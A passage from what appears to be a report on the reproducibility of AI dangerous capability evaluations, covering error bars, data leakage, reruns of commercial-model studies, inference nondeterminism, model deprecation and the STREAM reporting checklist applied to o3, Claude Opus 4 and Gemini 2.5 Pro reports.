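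These ranges are far wider than the rule of thumb in computer security, which is to accept a result within 5% of the reported value. Here that means a score from 50 to 54, and about two out of three faithful reruns on the same questions would fall outside that range.

Running the test several times and averaging the results helps, up to a point. If the average stayed at 52%, the interval would shrink as follows:

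| Runs on the same 100 questions | Standard error (points) | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 61.8% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 60.0% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 58.2% |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 57.7% |

Four runs would be enough to put the whole interval below the threshold, and further runs would add little. If the average were 55%, however, even unlimited runs would leave the upper end at about 61%, so the developer would need more questions.

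How much the extra runs help depends on the assumption about difficulty. If a model always got the same 52 questions right and the same 48 wrong, every rerun would give exactly 52, but the standard error would still be five points, because another set of 100 questions might have been harder or easier. The identical scores might therefore make an outsider too confident in the result. Wang makes this point about studies that measure uncertainty only by repeating a test on the same questions.

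Lowering the temperature is a bad way to make reruns agree. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and may turn variation in the answers, which averaging over reruns can remove, into variation between questions that remains after averaging.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the American standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on the broader population of similar questions. Reruns can establish benchmark accuracy very precisely, but dangerous capability thresholds almost always concern something broader, since an attacker will not limit their questions to those in the test.

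### An error that survives every rerun

Data leakage occurs when information that a model should not have during a test gets into its training or its test data. The model then looks better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three broad forms in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023):

- The researcher does not keep the training and test data properly separate, for example by leaving copies of the same record in both.
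- The model uses information that would not be available in practice. One study predicted whether patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it.
- The test data differ from the cases the claim is about. A model might, for instance, claim to work on new patients after a test on patients who were also in the training data.

Their main example is predicting civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to study which countries were at risk. In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported that random forests, a more flexible machine learning method, did far better, with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

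An earlier version of the paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), traces the error. The test data covered years after 2000 and had 896 rows, of which only 19 recorded the start of a war. More than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the model's 90 variables had no values. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates from a program that they ran on the training and test data together. The program's inputs included the column that recorded war or peace.

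The estimates for each test row therefore depended on whether a war had actually started. For agricultural exports, an important variable in the model, the program put many of the estimates for peaceful cases into a narrow band. A random forest can learn that values in that band indicate peace, but logistic regression can learn only that risk rises or falls as a variable increases, so it benefited less.

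Kapoor and Narayanan reran the original analysis, then corrected it by filling in missing test data without using the test outcomes. They did the same for three logistic regression models from earlier work by Fearon and Laitin, Collier and Hoeffler, and Hegre and Sambanis, which Muchlinski's team had used for comparison.

| AUC | Random forest | Fearon and Laitin | Collier and Hoeffler | Hegre and Sambanis |
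|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Rerun | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Corrected | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The random forest result is reproducible by this report's definition, but not by Kapoor and Narayanan's, which also requires the analysis to be correct. The corrected numbers are imprecise because there were only 19 wars and almost all the data were still estimates. The random forest's large advantage has gone, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 is too small to show that logistic regression is better.

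Kapoor and Narayanan made the cause clearer with a simulation. They created a dataset with one variable and one outcome, deleted some of the values and filled them in with the original program. The more data they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared to be, which should not happen with a real forecasting method.

Other researchers had already published two critiques of the 2016 paper, and Muchlinski and colleagues had replied with revised code, but the error remained. A researcher who had written one of the critiques used the filled-in training data for a new analysis, as did another team, and both reported that machine learning was much better than logistic regression. The other team's best model had a reported AUC of 0.91. A rerun also gave 0.91, but correcting the error lowered it to 0.75. Sharing materials had spread the mistake, which is a risk that critics of the NeurIPS code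 policy had raised.

Shared code and data also made it possible to discover the leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on civil war prediction that had a proper test set and complete public code and data. Four contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to inspect what the code did to the data, which takes far more thought than running it.

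### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on their project site, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

These counts cover only known cases and are weak evidence of the overall rate. The list draws on reviews in which researchers had already reported errors, and the proportion of affected papers varies widely, from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. Medical fields also appear often, probably because researchers in them check their work more. In their AI Snake Oil post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total of about 650 is a vast underestimate. That seems likely, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

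Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions that ask researchers to argue, for example, that the test data had no influence on training. This is more demanding than ticking a box, and they report that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers. But they acknowledge that researchers can fill it in wrongly, and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

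### Which way the errors lean

Leakage usually raises a score, as do several other common faults in machine learning papers. Authors have more reason to look hard for the cause of a disappointing result than to question a good one. Pineau and colleagues describe a bias towards publishing positive results, and add that publishing a new finding takes much less evidence than overturning an old one. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study of language processing in which experiments repeated under the same conditions gave worse results than reported more often than better ones. People who reproduce papers have therefore learned to look for inflated scores.

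A developer that wants to release a model benefits from low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. A low score supports a release with ordinary safeguards, while a high one may mean delay, extra cost or restrictions on who can use the model. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody cheats. The team has a reason to check for leaked questions and faulty marking when a model does unexpectedly well, but it may move on to the next test when the model does badly, even though better prompts or tools might have raised the score.

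In ordinary research, the scores reported for older methods are sometimes too low, because a new method looks better when the older one does badly. Pineau and colleagues mention studies in which new methods lost their advantage once somebody tuned the old ones more thoroughly. The effect can be large. Henderson's team found that PPO, a popular algorithm, earned an average reward of 2,790 on a simulated hopping robot when it used a small network and only 61 when it used a larger one. The standard error of the lower figure was 33, so a rerun with the larger network would almost certainly have given another very low score.

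As a remedy, Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning the older method until it at least matches its original published performance. A similar check would help with dangerous capability evaluations. Before testing a new model, a team could try its prompts and tools on an older model that other testers have studied. If the older model scored well below what others had obtained, the team would know that its methods were too weak. The check can't prove that they are strong enough for the new model, which may need different prompts.

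### Repeating a weak test

The agent experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues give a clear example of a stable underestimate, although they concern ordinary programming. With a minimal set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 20.4% of the tasks at a temperature of zero and 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0.

All ten runs at temperature zero scored between 18.2% and 21.4%, and all ten at the higher temperature scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. If the threshold had been 25%, an outsider who faithfully repeated the test at zero would have put the model below it every time. Agreement between those runs shows how little the score varies by chance, but it can't show the effect of temperature, which was the same in each run. Another model tested, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperatures tried, so testers can't assume that a setting that works for one model will work for the next.

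The number of attempts also affects the score. With a fuller set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Either number may be the right one to use, depending on the threat. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system can try repeatedly and will know when an attempt works. Someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether one answer was correct, so the single-attempt score may be closer to the help they would get.

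An outsider who suspects weak elicitation should therefore not just rerun the developer's test, but also keep the same questions and checkpoint, change the prompts, tools or number of attempts, and see whether the score rises. In the NeurIPS grid, this is a test of robustness. A higher score would be direct evidence that the published one was too low. Failure to raise the score is weaker evidence that the published one was accurate, and its strength depends on the outsider's skill and effort.

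Trying many prompts in search of a higher score can produce one by chance. Suppose the outsider tries 20 equally good prompts, and the model's true average on the 100 questions is 52%. With the variation in answers from the earlier example, the best of the 20 would score about 60% by luck alone. The worst would score about 44%, which a developer hoping for a low score could report just as misleadingly. To avoid this, the outsider can choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure the model's score with that prompt on another.

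### Reasons a danger score may be too high

Developers have an incentive to underestimate dangerous capabilities, but they may also want to advertise a capability that worries their safety teams. For example, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software could help criminals, but it also appeals to companies that want to protect their systems. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want its biology model to be good at biology, and it reported that the model met its "High" threshold.

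Developers also do things that raise their own danger scores, as Anthropic did when it tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, so a published score isn't necessarily too low. Developers' incentives are a reason for outsiders to check for underestimates, but outsiders can't use those incentives to calculate how large the underestimates are.

Leaked test questions can push a score up too. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. NIST began an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

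In a dangerous capability evaluation, leaked questions might cause a false alarm and lead a developer to apply safeguards that the model does not need. The developer might also use the leak as an excuse to dismiss a high score that mostly reflected real capability. Rerunning the old questions would give the high score again in both cases, so telling them apart requires new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does worse on these by much more than chance would explain, it had probably memorised some of the old answers.

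## Rerunning published studies of commercial language models

A second team can tell a chance result from a weak test only if the model stays the same between runs. Researchers using a commercial model through the developer's service can't count on that, because the developer decides which version they get, how the servers run it and when to withdraw it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this matters by trying to repeat recent studies that used OpenAI's models.

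### From 85 papers to five reruns

Their review covered 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, all of which included experiments with language models. Seventy-eight were from ICSE. The team added seven from ASE that had an ACM artefact badge, expecting these to be easier to run.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experimented with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
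| Seemed to have complete, working code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Not reproduced | 3 |

Most of the obstacles to rerunning these studies had little to do with commercial models. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to be usable. Among the 18 that looked promising, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of other software, which affected six papers each. Faulty code affected five papers, as did withdrawn models, the only problem specific to commercial services.

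The team repaired what it could, for instance by installing older versions of libraries, but did not ask the authors for help because it thought this might bias the results. Authors' help resolved many of the problems in the psychology studies, and some of the 13 papers that failed at this stage might have run with it. The sample covers only one developer and two conferences, so the result of none out of five cannot be generalized to all research on commercial models.

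Money was a minor obstacle. The five reruns cost less than $600 in total, and about three-quarters of that went on one study.

### How the team judged a match

Because a language model's answers vary, Angermeir and colleagues planned to run each study 30 times, or until they had spent $500 on it. They then used a Bayesian bootstrap, which estimates how widely results spread without assuming a particular distribution. It gives the runs random weights, finds the percentiles of the weighted results, repeats this 10,000 times and averages the percentiles to produce a range that should contain about 95% of single runs. The team considered the originally reported value likely to be reproducible if it was inside this range.

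| Original study | Task | Model version given | Reported values inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | Translating programs into other languages | no | neither of 2 |
| Ahmed | Summarising code | no | none |
| Siddiq | Writing search patterns | in the paper but not the code | 5 of 26 |
| Zhou | Finding security flaws in code | no | about two-thirds |
| Xiao | Parsing log files | yes | 25 of 32 |

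Under this rule, the more a measure varies between reruns, the more easily a published score counts as a match. In Zhou's study, the precision of one configuration (the share of its warnings that were correct) varied from 50% to 82% between runs, so the reported 75.2% counts as a match, but so would 55%. In Xiao's study, a reported score of 0.881 failed because the reruns ranged from 0.896 to 0.902, a difference that few users of the program would notice. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about the match with Zhou's results.

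A rerun can also reproduce a study's findings without reproducing its exact numbers. Most of Siddiq's values were outside the range, but the trends were the same, such as better results when the model had more attempts.

### Two failed reproductions

Pan and colleagues tested how well language models translate programs from one programming language to another, and reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs. Angermeir's team reran this part of the study 15 times and got a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the reported figure was 85.5% and the range in the reruns was 50.1% to 54.5%. No rerun of either experiment scored above 56%, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between the published and rerun results.

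The original result may still have been correct. Pan's paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so the team had to choose a version and used gpt-4-0613. The team also had to build the environment for running the translated programs, using the software versions listed in the paper. A fault in that environment could have made correct translations fail.

Saved outputs could separate these explanations without access to GPT-4. If about 80% of Pan's original translations still passed in the rebuilt environment, the difference would lie in the model or how the team used it. If only half passed, the environment or the marking would be the likely cause.

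Rerunning Ahmed's study changed a conclusion as well as a number. Ahmed and colleagues had proposed helping a model summarise a piece of code by adding information about the code to the prompt. When Angermeir's team tried this with a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the ordinary prompt with Python and PHP. A developer that reuses an older model's prompts in a dangerous capability evaluation could lower the new model's performance in the same way.

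### What the artefact badges showed

Eighteen of the 85 papers had an ACM badge, though these were not the same 18 that had looked ready to run. Fifteen or 16 of them (the paper gives both counts) had the "Reusable" badge, which requires complete, working and well-documented materials. A year after the conferences, eight did not meet that standard, and may never have met it. Four were incomplete, three did not work and one lacked adequate instructions.

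Most of the materials Angermeir and colleagues examined had not changed since the conferences. The original reviewers may have missed the faults, or the materials may have stopped working because other software they relied on changed. The researchers can't determine which, because ACM lets each conference design its own checks and the reviewers' assessments are not public.

ACM's badge for evaluated artefacts also covers only a study's materials, and a separate badge covers its results. Pan's and Siddiq's studies both had the artefact badge, but their results did not reproduce. A badge for a dangerous capability evaluation would need a date and a clear statement of what the reviewers ran, since checking the code doesn't show whether the tested model is still available.

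### Withdrawn and changing models

OpenAI had withdrawn some of the models in these studies before ICSE 2024 took place that April. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a history of its model shutdowns, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-003, one of the models in Siddiq's study. It gives two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, which Ahmed had used for most experiments, and the later one is also 4 January 2024.

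The reruns now have the same problem. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026, about six months after the paper by Angermeir's team appeared at ICSE 2026, as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The team used those versions for four of its five reruns. Other researchers can inspect the team's code and data, but they can't use OpenAI's standard service to repeat the experiment that produced the 45.6% to 55.3% range.

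Newer models are on a similar schedule. OpenAI currently lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, 16 months after the date in the model's name. GPT-5-mini, one of the models tested on FIKA-BENCH, is due to shut down the same day. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but a preview model may get only two weeks. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which suggests that OpenAI keeps at least some withdrawn models for a time.

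The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI gives each fixed version a dated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, but also offers undated names that it can point to a newer version. In November 2023 it released an updated GPT-3.5 Turbo and recommended the undated name as the replacement for the June version. A paper that reports only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore refer to either version. The ChatGPT app also switches paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. A researcher who collected answers through the app might therefore get some from each model.

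Using a dated name should prevent this, because OpenAI promises not to change such a version in ways that affect its outputs. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise but couldn't, because too few of the original studies had fixed a version. Xiao's study did fix a version, and it had one of the two best results, but a single case is little evidence.

Ideally, outsiders could check which model is answering. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested a cheap way to check a model's family. Language models divide text into tokens, and many services report how many tokens each prompt contained. Chen sent the same 30 texts to two services and subtracted one service's counts from the other's. If both models divide text in the same way, the difference should be the same for every text, because any fixed hidden instructions add the same number of tokens each time. The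 score was the share of texts with the most common difference.

The method perfectly separated related from unrelated models on the 12 pairs used to set its pass mark. Only six of 12 new pairs gave usable data, and the method recognised two of the four related pairs among them. A high score doesn't prove that a model is unchanged, because two different models, GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 Flash, scored a perfect 1.0. This is a small trial of one method, and others may do better, but it shows why researchers can't assume they would be able to detect an update from outside.

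### Scores without settings

Even when the right version of a model is available, a second team needs to know how the first one used it. Of the 85 papers in Angermeir's review, 50 reported their prompts, only 29 gave the temperature, and only 14 gave the other settings that control how the model picks words.

Published scores for new models are no better documented. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects test results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other sources, and flags missing information. The system held 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and 202 of those results lacked the temperature, the maximum answer length or both.

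Three organisations published GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The gap is about 71 problems, far more than random variation would normally produce. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup probably explain it. Without the settings, readers can't tell which difference mattered or which score better reflects what GPT-5 can do.

Developers' own reports gave especially little detail. For 180 model-test combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

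These figures cover only the records the system collected, and a developer may have published some settings elsewhere. The software that matches different names for the same test was right only 77.4% of the time in a check, so some apparent conflicts may involve two different tests. But a result can pass without the random seed, the hardware or several other details needed for an exact rerun, so the 11 GPT-5 results that passed may not be reproducible either.

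In a dangerous capability evaluation, a 14-point gap could easily determine whether a model appears to be above or below a threshold. A developer that wanted a low score would not have to falsify anything if it could choose the settings and not report them.

### Why fixed settings still give different answers

At a temperature of zero, a language model always chooses the most probable token, but its answers can vary, as they did in the agent experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

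Computers round most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

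A computer that always adds in the same order always makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone would not make answers vary. But a commercial service processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch is larger when the server is busy. The programs that do the arithmetic change the order of addition in long sums depending on the batch size, to keep the hardware fully occupied. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service.

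These differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their ranking and alter the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant programs with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

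This fix has a cost. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the usual software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, while the first version of the fix took 55 and an improved one 42. Other developers have since worked on making it cheaper:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the approach to SGLang, a popular program for running language models.
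- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual fast way, then checks it and goes back to redo any part that fails the check.
- *CoRun* (2026) uses padding and scheduling, because identical arithmetic for every possible batch size is stricter than necessary.
- *BlockLock* (2026), from November, fixes the batch size and protects only the requests that need to be reproducible.

*BlockLock* also notes that current systems do not provide reproducibility in practice. Still, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) seems right to call exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem". The remaining obstacle for closed models is that only the developer can choose how its servers do the arithmetic, even though some services let outsiders choose the temperature.

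*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making models deterministic, defending variability as an essential part of how they behave. The concern is reasonable for safety tests, since a model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and help the hundredth time, and a single repeatable answer would probably miss that. A developer can keep this variability and still make the full set of answers repeatable by sampling many answers at a normal temperature, recording the seed for each one and using deterministic software.

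Exact repetition is useful for checking records, though it does not narrow a score's error bars. If a developer keeps the model, software and seeds, someone with access can regenerate a transcript and see whether it matches the saved one word for word. They would also need the same kind of hardware, because the lab's fix does not guarantee identical results on different machines.

### Code and data without the model

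Gundersen's team at least partly reproduced 86% of papers with public code and data, against 33% of those with data alone. In Angermeir's study, the corresponding result was two of the five papers whose code ran, or two of the 18 that had seemed complete. These groups are too small and too different to compare directly, and many of the failures came from ordinary faults in the materials. But the studies whose code ran and still failed to reproduce show a limit of Gundersen's finding. Code and data were usually enough to retrain the models in Gundersen's papers, while the code for a GPT-4 study does little more than send requests to OpenAI's service, and the data can't be used to recreate the model.

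Shared artefacts are still useful, since Angermeir's team could not have compared any numbers without them. They also let a second team run the same test on an open model, as half of the 85 papers had done. Testing an open model is a good way to find out whether a finding holds more widely, and the model remains available after a commercial one is withdrawn. But like the substitutions that the ICML event allowed, it can't confirm a claim about a particular closed model.

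### What a developer can keep

A developer can preserve things that an outside author never had, most importantly the exact checkpoint behind each score, including any version with the safeguards removed. It can also keep the serving software, the settings and complete logs of the prompts, answers, tool use and grades. A second team can use the logs to regrade the saved answers and find grading errors without running the model again. With the checkpoint, the developer can also run an improved test on an old model, as Anthropic did when it reported results on both versions of its virology test for two earlier models.

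Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It commits the company to keeping the weights of all models it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retiring them, along with concerns about users, safety and the models' own welfare.

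The commitment was not designed for checking evaluations. It does not mention test logs or reruns by outsiders, and it may not cover every checkpoint behind a published score. Several scores in the Mythos 5.1 system card came from an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic would have to keep only if it counted as a model in significant internal use. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz also raises the problem of what happens if the company closes, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

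Keeping the weights also doesn't give anyone access to them. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its app, and to developers and researchers on request (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number.

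That cost is a good reason not to keep every old model open to the public, but a much weaker reason to refuse a rerun, because a test needs the model for only hours or days. The developer can then put it back in storage. Anthropic describes preserving weights as a small, low-cost step. Extending the commitment to every checkpoint behind a published safety score, along with its logs, would mostly require more storage and better record-keeping.

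## A reporting checklist for dangerous capability evaluations

A developer that keeps the checkpoint, settings and logs behind a dangerous capability score still has to decide how much to publish about them. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what outsiders need to know to judge a dangerous capability evaluation. They took the NeurIPS checklist as a precedent, calling it perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning.

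Version 1 covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of questions or tasks.

### The 28 criteria

STREAM's eight authors include staff of SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR, and GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. They started from an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

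| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attack the test is about, the scores that would suggest danger or rule it out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, how reliable the marking is |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in place, the prompts and tools |
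| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, error bars, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored, how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a report either gives a human baseline or explains why there isn't one. Normally at most 23 criteria apply to one test. Only 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, because evaluators mark it with an answer key.

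Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one. A report that misses any part of the minimum gets nothing for that criterion, even if it includes some of the extra details. These are four examples:

| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was the released one, and whether safeguards were on | If none was the released version, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
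| Elicitation | How testers prompted the model, how they sampled answers, and any tools or supporting software | A detailed account, including the temperature and limits on time or answer length |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Falsification | What evidence could have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

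A report can therefore get half a point for elicitation without giving the temperature or the maximum answer length, although both are missing from nearly all the published GPT-5 scores described earlier.

A developer can also get full credit for admitting that it did not do something, such as compare its automatic grader with human experts, if it gives a brief explanation. The NeurIPS checklist similarly accepts "no" with a good justification. This makes sense for a reporting standard, because a penalty for admitting omissions would encourage developers to hide them.

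McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with sample answers about invented systems. In one example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional supporting software, and 63.7% when it also has higher limits and testers keep the best of five answers. If the developer's cut-off were 60%, the model would exceed it only under the third set of conditions, and readers could see this if all three results were published.

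The example of error bars is less helpful. The invented model's scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, apparently between runs, and the report gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% based on ten runs. Variation between runs alone would give almost the same interval, since 1.96 × 8.2 / √10 is about 5.1 points. The interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which can be larger. A developer that copied this method would meet the criterion with error bars too narrow.

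### Good reporting of a bad test

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported. A report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

They also count only what is in the model report itself, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence from several documents. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the developer's report does not, the report fails on that point. A missing item may be available elsewhere, so a low grade does not prove that the developer kept something secret.

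McCaslin and colleagues think a report must fully satisfy every applicable criterion to give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny, but they kept the half points to reward partial efforts.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to meet it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available.

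For most tests, two of the three analysts graded each criterion separately and noted the passages that supported their judgement. All three then discussed the grades, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. Because time was short, only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report, though all three discussed it afterwards.

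This procedure is careful and far better than asking developers to grade themselves. However, all three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and other people might interpret its criteria differently. Their account of the method also leaves out how often the two analysts agreed, which STREAM's criteria include for tests marked by people.

The grades varied considerably between tests:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
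|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and a weapons-knowledge test (its joint best) | 5 | 19 |

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any test in any report received. By this measure, developers had fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. The total of 16 is much higher than any single test achieved because it combines the best results from three reports. It is useful mainly as evidence that the requirements are realistic, since at least one company had already published the information.

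Each company could easily have improved its reporting of VCT results by following a competitor's example. Google DeepMind labelled its confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled confidence intervals.

No report met the other seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them in detail: sample questions, full accounts of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

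Leaving out a sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic's report gave a score on 33 biological weapons questions that outsiders could not inspect. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, so they had little basis for interpreting the score. Publishing one question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped, with little risk of leaking the test into later models' training data.

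A low score is hard to interpret when a report omits elicitation details. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", but readers who do not know what the testers tried cannot estimate how far above that bound the model's real ability might be. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold these details to protect trade secrets or to avoid giving attackers ideas, and recommend that an independent organisation see the full details and vouch for them.

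The companies partly addressed falsification. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither set out what combination of results would have led to a different verdict. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of such a rule, under which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is scoring above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

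Reed and colleagues accept the reasonable objection that a developer cannot foresee how all the evidence will fit together, so they ask only for an indicative list that the developer can revise openly. That seems a modest request, and the list would make it harder for the developer to move a threshold after seeing the results.

### Two models with the same score

OpenAI's o3 report shows how a missing sentence can mislead readers about the VCT. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would likely conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

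SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's tests using this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, tested by OpenAI | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| All correct answers, tested by SecureBio | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

If both models answered all 322 questions in the final version of the VCT, and we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the 9-point difference is

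√(0.44 × 0.56 / 322 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 322) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The difference is more than twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions would usually make the comparison more precise.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get higher scores. That is possible, but 59% would be a low ceiling. The tie could also reflect differences in the questions, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different ones. It could also be partly luck, since two scores of 59% on about 320 questions are compatible with a true difference of up to roughly 8 points in either direction. With confidence intervals, readers could have seen that the tie was weak evidence of no progress.

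OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, but readers also needed an explanation of why this mattered, such as "We used an easier format in which a model picks only one answer, so these scores may not show an improvement over o1." STREAM calls for this kind of explanation when a developer departs from the test designer's recommended method. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned that the format was easier. It clearly explained its changes to another test, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

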